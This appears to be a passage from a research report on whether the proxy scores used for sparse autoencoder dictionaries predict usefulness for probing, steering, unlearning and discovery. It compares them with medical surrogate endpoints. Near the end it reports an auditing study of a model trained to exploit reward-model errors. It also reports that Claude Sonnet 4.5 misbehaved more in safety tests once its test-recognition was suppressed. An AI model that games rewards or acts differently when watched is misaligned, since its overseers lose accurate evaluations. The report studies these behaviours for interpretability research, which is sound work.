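Peng and colleagues' main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text, such as what makes people click on a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), which extends the method, describes three steps. Researchers use a dictionary to turn each text into a list of latent values, select the latents that best predict the outcome, and ask a language model to describe them. The descriptions become hypotheses, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

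They also cite a comparison of two versions of the language model OLMo 2, in which a dictionary-based method discovered that the larger version was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". In another case, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of a sparse autoencoder to study how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active. The model therefore seemed to plan its rhyme in advance, and experiments that altered its activity supported this.

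Errors in a latent also matter less for discovery than for detection. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but researchers can still use it to form a hypothesis about protests, then test that hypothesis by labeling the headlines another way. A monitor for harmful requests has no second check, so every request the latent misses gets through.

The evidence for discovery is promising but more limited than the evidence against probing. The same five researchers wrote both the argument for discovery and the original hypothesis study. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had more mixed results. Its dictionary-based hypotheses captured more of what distinguished one model from several others than hypotheses from language models alone, but did about as well or slightly worse when comparing only two models. Dictionaries were cheaper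 to use, especially when researchers reused the same datasets.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested something closer to an unknown concept by training dictionaries on images without tench, a kind of fish, and then checking how well their latents could represent tench. It concludes that dictionaries may be able to detect concepts absent from their training, perhaps because they would represent such concepts unusually badly. But the researchers selected the latents using pictures they knew showed tench. The test therefore shows that a dictionary can cope with an unfamiliar concept, but it doesn't show that the dictionary would reveal one to someone who wasn't looking for it.

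A surrogate is only good or bad for a particular outcome. LDL cholesterol is a validated surrogate for heart attacks, and failing to predict fractures wouldn't change that. Similarly, if a dictionary is meant for discovery, a proxy score may be good even if it fails to predict probing accuracy. But researchers should state the purpose before they see the results, or they could defend any score by switching to an outcome that nobody has tested. The DeepMind team also cared about detecting harmful requests in its own right.

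The scores have not been validated for discovery either. The successes that Peng and colleagues cite compare dictionaries with other methods rather than with each other, so they have the same limitation as the failures. To validate a score for discovery, researchers would have to train dictionaries in different ways and check whether those with better scores produce more hypotheses that hold up. The result could differ from the result for probing. For example, splitting "animal" into many narrow latents makes it harder to detect every animal with a few latents, but a single latent for all animals could not have shown that the model was planning to write "rabbit".

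## Steering and unlearning compared with simpler methods

A latent makes a good probe if it is active in the right places. Steering and unlearning are stricter tests, because the researcher changes the latent's value and judges what the model then writes. Both start from a known concept, so the argument that dictionaries are better suited to discovery applies to them too. But researchers had hoped to use dictionaries to control models as well as study them.

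### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering and detection methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. The steering test measures how well each method gets the model to include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem. The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for concept, instruction and fluency. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* used the same score.

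Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept in front of the request. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept, and LoReFT instead trains a small edit to the activations. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and steers with the result. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction from labelled examples for both steering and detection. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, list the published steering scores for Gemma-2-9B:

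| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Dictionary latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the dictionary on steering at both layers. Difference-in-means clearly beat the dictionary at layer 20 but barely beat it at layer 31, so not every simple method steers well. Dictionaries also lost on detection, where methods such as difference-in-means did best.

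AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, which a language model had written from the text that activated each latent. To test the dictionary on a concept, AxBench steered with the latent described. If the description is "sailing" but the latent is active on any mention of wind, the dictionary steers towards wind and scores zero. The wrong description doesn't lower the scores of prompting and fine-tuning, because they work from the word "sailing" and never use the latent.

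AxBench is therefore partly a test of automatically written descriptions. A dictionary can score badly because a latent steers poorly or because its description is wrong. A description can also correctly identify what activates a latent but be wrong about what the latent makes the model write.

In the last row of the table, the latent used for each concept was the one that best detected it in labelled examples, so a wrong description could no longer pair a concept with the wrong latent. The scores hardly changed, so bad descriptions are unlikely to be the whole problem. A latent that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it.

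### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

Arad and colleagues measured detection and production separately for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions, and took the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are among those 20.

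For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model continued the neutral words "In my experience," and looked at which of the 20 tokens now ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the model's vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is approximately

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

A latent scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes the model almost certain to output one of its tokens. On one processor, the calculation takes about six seconds per latent, or roughly 27 hours for a dictionary with 16,000 latents.

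Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. One latent in layer 8 of the smaller model was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

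A few latents scored high on both, but steering with them often produced words that accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

These findings are evidence against using the automated interpretability score to choose latents for steering. The description "the word *primary*" would predict the layer 8 latent's activity well and earn a high score, so a researcher who chose by interpretability would probably pick a latent that cannot steer. This failure at the level of individual latents is compatible with the weak positive correlation between interpretability and steering across whole dictionaries (a tau of 0.30), because the two averages can rise together even if the best-described latents in each dictionary steer no better than the rest.

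The evidence is indirect, though, because the input score is different from the interpretability score. A latent that is active just before the word "hair" would have an input score of 0 but could still have an accurate description. Arad and colleagues cite a more direct result from Paulo and colleagues, who found a weak negative correlation, on average, between how well a latent's description fits its activity and the latent's causal effect on the output.

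Much of the apparent conflict between the two scores comes from comparing early layers with late ones, but someone choosing latents from a finished dictionary compares latents in the same layer. In the late layers, nearly all input scores are close to zero, so they are of little use for prediction.

### The gain from choosing latents by their output

Steering improved when Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores. They had the model continue 50 short openings and counted how often any of a latent's 20 tokens appeared. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9. It also rose among latents from later layers alone, so the improvement doesn't come only from selecting later layers.

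This test is somewhat circular, since the output score already measures whether amplifying the latent promotes the same 20 tokens, and "In my experience," is one of the 50 openings. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge looks for the concept in the latent's description. The filter helped there too:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
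| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain, based on comparing their filtered scores with those published in AxBench. Within their own experiment, the filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Their unfiltered dictionary already scored much higher than the published one, a difference they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge.

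The way they combined the ratings probably contributed as well. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one answer expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction, another follows the instruction but ignores the concept, and both are fluent. Under AxBench's method, both answers score zero. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2.

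The claim that the filtered dictionary is competitive with supervised methods is therefore weaker than it looks. The dictionary reached 91 percent of LoRA's score at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, though its score was about half of prompting's or less. However, these comparisons use published scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting.

When the filter rejects a latent, it also discards that latent's concept, so the dictionary is tested on the concepts it handles best, while the other methods' published scores cover all the concepts. CAST also admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, but its placebo patients had met the same requirement. A fair comparison would require rerunning the other methods on the concepts that remain after filtering.

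Other researchers have also moved towards choosing latents by their effects. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model's reasoning strategy. It discards the more than 99 percent of latents that don't make a strategy's keywords more likely, then ranks the rest by how well they control the model. The method controlled the strategy over 15 percent better than existing methods, and redirecting the model's reasoning raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

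*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones to use for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a trained probe's direction steered about equally well. Some of these may be fragments of a concept that the dictionary has split, and ranking by activity alone can miss them.

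### Choosing latents with labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and they treated the latent as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share passes a threshold. They then scored every pairing of latent and tag with a modified F1:

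$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the posts the latent detects correctly, $FP$ counts its false alarms, and $FN$ counts the posts it misses. The weight $w$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. With Jørgensen and Hansen's setting, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag that applies to 1 percent of posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the best 50 pairs.

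This rule allows a latent to miss some examples of its concept, which suits steering. A latent that misses many posts about baseball may still make the model write about baseball. Feature absorption, which causes such misses, should therefore harm detection more than steering, as long as the latent's direction is still right.

On several forums, the selected latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but they did worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler tags. Steering scored nearly as high as prompting for expressing the concept, so the gap in the overall score must come mostly from steered answers being less fluent or following the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

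The approach needs labelled text, whereas dictionaries are attractive partly because they need no labels. Anyone with labels can also use them for difference-in-means or fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen compared steering with prompting on the same concepts, but they took their LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. They also kept only the 50 best pairs from a dictionary with 131,000 latents, so the method largely determines which concepts are steered. This selection may explain why labelled examples helped here and not in AxBench, where the concepts were fixed in advance and many may have had no good latent.

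Better labels explain only part of the improvement, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original automatic descriptions. The tuning also did not simply fit the evaluation data, since Jørgensen and Hansen set their parameters on one layer and seven forums and held out the other layer and four forums.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results partly contradict those of Arad and colleagues, who concluded that a latent's activity is a poor predictor of how well it steers. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their selection, steering got only slightly worse, so they could find useful latents from activity alone. The two groups may have measured different kinds of activity. Arad and colleagues looked at the few tokens that activate a latent most, which favours latents for single words. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents that are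 active throughout posts on a subject, and these may be more likely to represent a topic that the model goes on to write about. The output score may also miss latents in earlier layers that act through later computation instead of directly promoting a word.

The result narrows the case against interpretability. A careful measure of when a latent is active can help in choosing latents for steering, even if the usual score, based on a generated description and a few passages, does not. However, Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B, so their evidence comes from a single language model.

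They also found that the AxBench judge made mistakes. When they steered with a latent for Spain, the model put a Spanish comment in some code, and the judge gave it zero for the concept. Steering with a latent labelled "cavalry" turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and the judge again gave zero. Such errors add noise and lower the scores of latents that produce something close to their label.

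### What the proxy scores have to do with steering

AxBench does not compare dictionaries with different proxy scores, but Jørgensen and Hansen provide a little evidence on sparsity. Their main dictionaries had an L0 of only about 10, and less sparse ones worked about equally well for steering, so L0 would not have helped to choose between them.

Reconstruction error can even drop out of steering altogether. Jørgensen and Hansen rebuild the activation with latent $f$ set to a chosen value $\alpha$, and then add back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. If $h_f$ is the latent's original value and $d_f$ its direction, everything else cancels and the steered activation is

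$$x' = x + (\alpha - h_f)\,d_f$$

Two dictionaries that share this one latent would steer identically, even if one explained 90 percent of the variance and the other 40 percent. Arad and colleagues use the dictionary's copy without adding the error back:

$$x' = \hat{x} + s\,a_{\max}\,d_f$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the value of the most active latent and $s$ sets the strength. With this method, a poor reconstruction damages the text before any steering has begun. Whether reconstruction error is relevant to steering therefore depends on a detail of the procedure. Even when the error cancels, though, it may still matter indirectly, because training to reduce it shapes the directions.

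### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) reported the first detailed test of unlearning in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They tried to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in two small Gemma chat models and measured success with multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one of the models.

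The researchers looked for latents that were often active on text about the dangerous subject and rarely active on general text. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a fixed negative value. Setting it to zero was ineffective. In one example, the model still assigned more than 99 percent probability to the right answer with the latent at zero, but assigned more than 99 percent to a wrong answer when the value reached about −20. The right answer evidently did not depend on the latent's normal contribution.

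Part of the effect may not depend on the latents' directions. Farrell and colleagues kept the chosen latents as triggers but pushed the activation in random directions instead. In one model this made the unlearning much weaker, as expected if the directions matter. In the other it worked just as well, which suggests that the latents were needed there only to detect the subject, and that any large disturbance to the activation would then have had the same effect.

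Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the established method used for comparison, fine-tunes the model to distort its activations on the dangerous subject while preserving them on ordinary text. Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The dictionary method damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but it increased the loss on general text less.

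Which of the two methods has the smaller side effects therefore depends on how one measures them. Loss on general text, like loss recovered, can hide damage to an ability that few passages need, so someone who wants to keep a model's knowledge of history should test the model on history questions.

RMU has weaknesses too. One model treated with it chose the first option on 62 percent of questions, up from 25 percent before treatment. Farrell and colleagues also cite work in which deleting one direction from the model's activations recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge. Their own method changes only the output and leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it offers no protection against anyone who has a copy of the model. They concluded that unlearning with dictionaries would need a large change in either training or intervention to succeed, and left open how unlearning depends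 on a dictionary's size and quality.

Later papers claim better results. Muhamed and colleagues proposed dynamic guardrails built from dictionaries in 2025. Ashuach and colleagues introduced CRISP the same year, aiming for unlearning that persists (cited in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, 2026). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a version of clamping, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive dictionaries. Even if these methods beat fine-tuning, that would support the proxy scores only if dictionaries with better scores also unlearned better.

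### Proxy scores and unlearning

There is very little evidence on that question. When Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, they found only one usable test set for unlearning, and the test runs only on Gemma models. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* to study how much data a dictionary needs, and they call unlearning the measure most sensitive to a dictionary's configuration.

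Their experiments resemble clinical trials because they compare dictionaries that differ only in their training data. Some dictionaries learned from a random sample of activations and others from a deliberately diverse one, in which each new activation is as far as possible from those already chosen. These are the results for ReLU dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, at the two weakest sparsity penalties in the study. Each cell gives the score for random data and then for diverse data:

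| Penalty | Training tokens | Interpretability | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 5 million | 0.703, 0.703 | 0.657, 0.639 | 0.006, 0.009 |
| 0.012 | 25 million | 0.704, 0.718 | 0.653, 0.634 | 0.002, 0.004 |
| 0.012 | 50 million | 0.715, 0.713 | 0.656, 0.625 | 0.009, 0.004 |
| 0.015 | 5 million | 0.696, 0.705 | 0.632, 0.622 | 0.006, 0.002 |
| 0.015 | 25 million | 0.713, 0.720 | 0.622, 0.613 | 0.024, 0.034 |
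| 0.015 | 50 million | 0.731, 0.736 | 0.628, 0.614 | 0.011, 0.004 |

Diverse data improved unlearning in three pairs and worsened it in three. The unlearning scores run from 0.002 to 0.034, so close to zero that most of the differences are probably noise. The correlation between interpretability and unlearning is about 0.17 across these 12 dictionaries and the two that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens at the same penalties. With 14 dictionaries, it would have to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant.

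The dictionaries in the table also have an unusually high L0, between about 840 and 1,400 compared with the usual 20 to 200, so sparser ones might unlearn better and differ more from each other. SAEBench includes about 100 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, enough for a more informative correlation if their unlearning scores were more spread out.

Diverse data had a clearer effect on the editing test, which is closely related to steering. It lowered the editing score in all six pairs, by 0.009 to 0.031. These differences exceed the 0.004 threshold for reliability in Chanin's audit, although Chanin measured noise on another dictionary. The interpretability score rose in four pairs and fell in one, but each change was too small to be reliable on its own. Across all their designs, models and amounts of data, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that diverse data gave the higher interpretability score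 in 79 percent of comparisons.

Choosing training data by the interpretability score would therefore tend to make editing worse. If editing is the outcome, this is close to the surrogate paradox, though the gains in interpretability are small. Loss recovered was a better guide, because it was also better with random data. Ghosh and colleagues found that diverse sampling selects unusually large activations, which may explain why the dictionary reconstructs ordinary ones less well.

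Good scores also do not show whether a dictionary contains a particular latent. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token version on reconstruction, but only 29 percent of its latents had a close match in that version. At 5 million tokens, the share was 2 percent. A researcher who finds a latent that steers well therefore cannot count on finding it in another dictionary with the same scores, although the other dictionary's latents are not necessarily worse.

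## How far the comparison with medicine holds

No one appears to have published a comparison between the scores used to judge sparse dictionaries and surrogate endpoints in medicine. The comparison in this report applies the medical literature to a new subject and is not an established position in interpretability research.

Researchers have drawn similar comparisons for other parts of AI. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) applies lessons from surrogate outcomes to tests of healthcare language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AI safety testing with early drug trials, though its subject is sample size. Surrogate Science, a project that studies surrogates across many fields, includes language models used in place of human raters.

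The closest work, Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), applies the trial-level method to products built on language models. Schultzberg treats each change to a product, such as a new prompt, as a clinical trial and examines whether changes that improve scores on an automated test also improve what users do. Schultzberg proves that a marker can satisfy Prentice's condition within every trial and still predict nothing from one trial to the next, and that the reverse is also possible. In 183 experiments from the website Upworthy, the relationship between changes in test scores and changes in user behavior was weak, even though the data measured both precisely. The paper's decision rule would have sent every change to a live experiment.

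### What carries over

In both fields, a plausible mechanism and a correlation seemed enough to justify relying on a marker. Doctors knew that extra heartbeats often preceded sudden death. Interpretability researchers believed that models represent concepts as directions, and saw that training for sparse and accurate reconstruction produced latents people could name. Both beliefs were reasonable, but neither shows that improving the marker further will help.

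Medicine still relies on surrogates that may not predict how patients fare. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) gives the example of aducanumab, which the FDA approved for Alzheimer's disease in 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. *Proxy Praxis* also cites a review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients, and only three of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

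Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a related problem in how interpretability papers word their claims. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. For example, showing that a classifier can read a concept from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that concept. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable results.

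Drug developers also began to target the marker itself. According to the Institute for Progress, the FDA relies on short-term surrogates in 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 percent for solid tumours. A 2015 study found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, and linked the difference to shorter trials. Researchers similarly choose between dictionary designs by their proxy scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a cycle in which researchers make a small change, defend it with these scores, and build on the winning variant. If the scores rank dictionaries badly, each round can add to the error.

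Training also optimises reconstruction error and sparsity directly, so a correlation found in existing dictionaries may not hold under further optimisation. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk abstract, makes the general argument with the example of a steam engine's governor, which adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. Optimising a surrogate likewise helps only while improvements in the surrogate match improvements in the target, and a correlation alone does not show when they will stop matching.

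Finally, a surrogate that works for one disease or drug can fail for another. Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol, as statins do, but increased deaths.

Dictionaries show signs of both problems. In SAEBench, ReLU's poor reconstruction matched its weak results on most measures, but reconstruction ranked Matryoshka too low. Reconstruction might still rank two variants of TopK correctly, but that would have to be tested separately. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) similarly warns that a surrogate that works in one group of patients may perform differently in a group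 with other characteristics.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Doctors use surrogates mainly because the real outcome takes years to observe. Checking a surrogate can also be slow. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025, even though it relied on trials that had already measured bone density.

Dictionary researchers have much less reason than medical researchers to delay testing. For his audit of SAEBench, Chanin saved 232 snapshots of dictionaries during training and ran the benchmark's tests on all of them. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries to compare them. Training a dictionary that researchers expect to be bad also raises no ethical objection. Researchers still need a measure such as reconstruction error during training, but that doesn't justify judging the finished dictionary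 by it.

The stakes also differ. Encainide killed patients directly, whereas a poor dictionary harms people only if someone relies on it, for instance to monitor a model for dangerous requests. More often, a poor dictionary wastes research effort. A researcher choosing which of two designs to try next can therefore act on a moderate correlation that would be far too weak for approving a drug. Someone who depends on a dictionary for safety should require stronger evidence.

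Medicine has outcomes that almost everyone accepts, above all death, but sparse dictionaries have no equivalent. The best L0 varies by task, and two versions of the same test sometimes give conflicting results. Among the similar Matryoshka dictionaries in Chanin's audit, probing with one latent and with ten ranked the dictionaries in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

Joshi and colleagues suggest why a dictionary might do well on one task and badly on another, though they present this as a question for research, not a finding. A linear classifier can work even if the dictionary has mixed the model's features together, because the classifier can learn to undo the mixing. Steering may require only that the group of directions for one concept be separate from the rest, while editing one piece of knowledge requires each feature to be separate. If this is right, a dictionary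 can be good enough for detection and useless for editing, and no single score will predict both.

Another difference is that very different dictionaries can have exactly the same reconstruction error. Ignoring the offset, a dictionary rebuilds an activation as $W_D h$, the latents' directions multiplied by their values. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_D h = (W_D A)(A^{-1} h)$$

The right-hand side describes a dictionary with different directions and latent values but the same output. For example, a latent for speech and a latent for music could become two blends of speech and music without changing the error. The sparsity penalty rules out many such blends because they usually need more active latents, but feature absorption shows that the penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary.

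Joshi and colleagues are right that a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the model's features. But their conclusion that reconstruction error and L0 "cannot be used for model selection" is too strong for trained dictionaries, because explained variance ranked four designs almost perfectly in one of the synthetic tests.

The famous medical cases are also more extreme than most of the evidence on dictionaries. A few results come close to a reversal. Matching Pursuit, for example, reconstructed synthetic data best but matched the true features poorly. In most of the others, the scores predict usefulness weakly or not at all. The surveys of cancer trials, in which most surrogates had low or medium correlations with survival, are therefore a better comparison than CAST.

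### Finding a hidden objective

Some tests of sparse dictionaries use tasks with little practical value, such as telling whether an athlete plays basketball. Researchers use probing, steering and unlearning tests because they hope that success will carry over to more important uses, such as discovering that a model has an objective its developers did not intend. These tests are therefore surrogates too. A proxy score that predicted their results perfectly could still fail to predict success in those uses, just as a marker that predicts tumour shrinkage may not predict survival.

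In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test closer to that use. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not identify it.

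This is encouraging, but with four teams using several tools each, we cannot tell how much the dictionaries contributed. The training data also included documents related to the hidden objective, so a good text search could help find it. There might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident.

The study did not compare dictionaries with different proxy scores either. Such a comparison would need many auditors or many models with different objectives, because people who have discovered a model's objective cannot investigate the same model again with another dictionary. Using surrogates is therefore easier to excuse as the outcome gets closer to real use.

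### Proxy tasks and their critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made tasks of this kind central to its work. In late 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should choose "proxy tasks" on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. A proxy task is something a method has to accomplish, such as detecting harmful requests, so it corresponds to a downstream task and not to a proxy score. Joshi and colleagues summarise the position as judging a field's progress by performance on well-chosen tasks rather than by internal measures such as reconstruction. The team thinks that working this way in 2024 would have helped it learn more quickly what dictionaries were good for.

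One of the team's main examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that misbehaved in 0 percent of certain safety tests. The model was good at recognising tests, so Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, regards this as good evidence for the approach, since a simple form of steering had turned a misleading result into a more believable one.

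The same review objects that the programme does not explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues do warn about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it, and advise researchers to look for weaknesses in their own tasks. But a researcher who has spent months on a task may not be the best person to find its flaws.

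The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a focus on tasks will crowd out understanding. Methods that examine a model's internals often take more work than methods that only use its outputs, and the two compete on the same tasks, so research that reveals something about the model without improving the result will tend to be abandoned. The post also criticises Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text. Anthropic itself says that the text can describe structure that is not in the activation. Such a method might help with a task for a while without correctly describing what the model is doing.

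This objection has some force, especially for research meant to discover unknown concepts. But claims to understand a model also need a test, since random networks can produce latents with convincing descriptions. The DeepMind programme partly allows for this, because a task can be to test a prediction that follows from a proposed explanation.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a task supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the task but fail at the ultimate goal. For example, English tests alone could not have shown whether the latent that detected "living room" in English but not in French was detecting the concept or only the English phrase.

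Their solution is to state the assumptions under which a method is guaranteed to recover the right concepts, and then check them. For example, sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. The method can separate sentiment from topic if the two sometimes change separately, but not if they always change together. A researcher who knows this can look for more varied data. The guarantees hold only if the assumptions do, and although these are hard to verify in a large language model, researchers at least know which conditions to test.

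Schultzberg offers a more practical way to detect when a task or score has stopped working. A team that accepts changes because of a score no longer measures the real outcome for those changes, so the score could stop predicting the outcome and the remaining data might not show it. Schultzberg therefore recommends fully testing a random sample of the accepted changes. Dictionary researchers could judge most new designs on quick tasks and send a few, chosen at random, to an auditing study.

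In medicine, the trials that follow accelerated approval are a safeguard similar to audits of proxy scores. But the Institute for Progress reports that cancer drugs typically stay on the market even when later studies show no improvement in survival. Audits of the scores used to judge sparse dictionaries are likewise useful only if researchers are willing to abandon a score that fails an audit.

### How to validate a proxy score

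A validation study for dictionaries could follow the medical method closely. Suppose researchers want to know whether explained variance is a good predictor of probing performance. Before training anything, they should choose the outcome, for example accuracy on the 113 probing datasets using five latents. They should also define the kind of change they are studying, such as modifications to a TopK dictionary that keep its size and L0 the same.

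For each change, researchers would train dictionaries with and without it, using the same language model, layer and data. They would repeat each version with several random starts, because a single run can easily give a misleading ranking of similar dictionaries. Each change would give one point on a graph, showing the differences in explained variance and probing accuracy, and the researchers would fit a line through the points.

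Ideally, researchers would measure explained variance on half of the training runs and probing accuracy on the other half. If both came from the same runs, a lucky random start could improve a dictionary's scores on both, making the two changes look related even if the modifications had no effect. Schultzberg similarly warns that correlated errors can exaggerate the relationship.

Independent errors, by contrast, make a good score look worse. Schultzberg corrects for them by subtracting the noise from the observed variances before calculating R-squared. Dictionary researchers could estimate that noise from the repeated runs.

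More runs do not help if a language model judges the outcome and its error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change raises the share of good steered answers from 50 to 55 percent. The judge passes 90 percent of the good answers from the old dictionary but only 80 percent of those from the new one, and it passes 10 percent of the bad answers from both. The measured share would fall from 50 to 48.5 percent. If the judge passed 90 percent of good answers from both, the measured share would rise by 4 points instead of the true 5. Researchers should therefore check the judge against human ratings for both versions.

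The following invented results show how the analysis would work for eight changes to a TopK dictionary. Each number is an average over several runs, in percentage points, and measurement noise is small enough to ignore.

| Change | Effect on explained variance | Effect on probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 |
| D | 3 | 1.0 |
| E | 4 | 0.7 |
| F | 5 | 1.8 |
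| G | 6 | 1.6 |
| H | 7 | 2.5 |

The line that fits these points best is

$$\text{effect on accuracy} = -0.52 + 0.40 \times \text{effect on explained variance}$$

An R-squared of 0.92 suggests that explained variance is an excellent surrogate for probing accuracy, but a small gain in explained variance would not be enough to conclude that a new dictionary is better at probing. The regression line does not pass through zero, so for a 1-point gain, the predicted change in accuracy is a drop of about 0.1 points. The smallest gain that would be enough, called the surrogate threshold effect, is about 3.2 points. At that value, the predicted gain in accuracy is 0.8 points, with a 95 percent prediction interval from zero to 1.6.

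Eight changes are also too few for a firm conclusion. The correlation is 0.96, but its 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 0.80, which is in the range that IQWiG considers unclear. Four runs of each version would already require 64 dictionaries, which is a lot of training but less than the SAEBench team has done.

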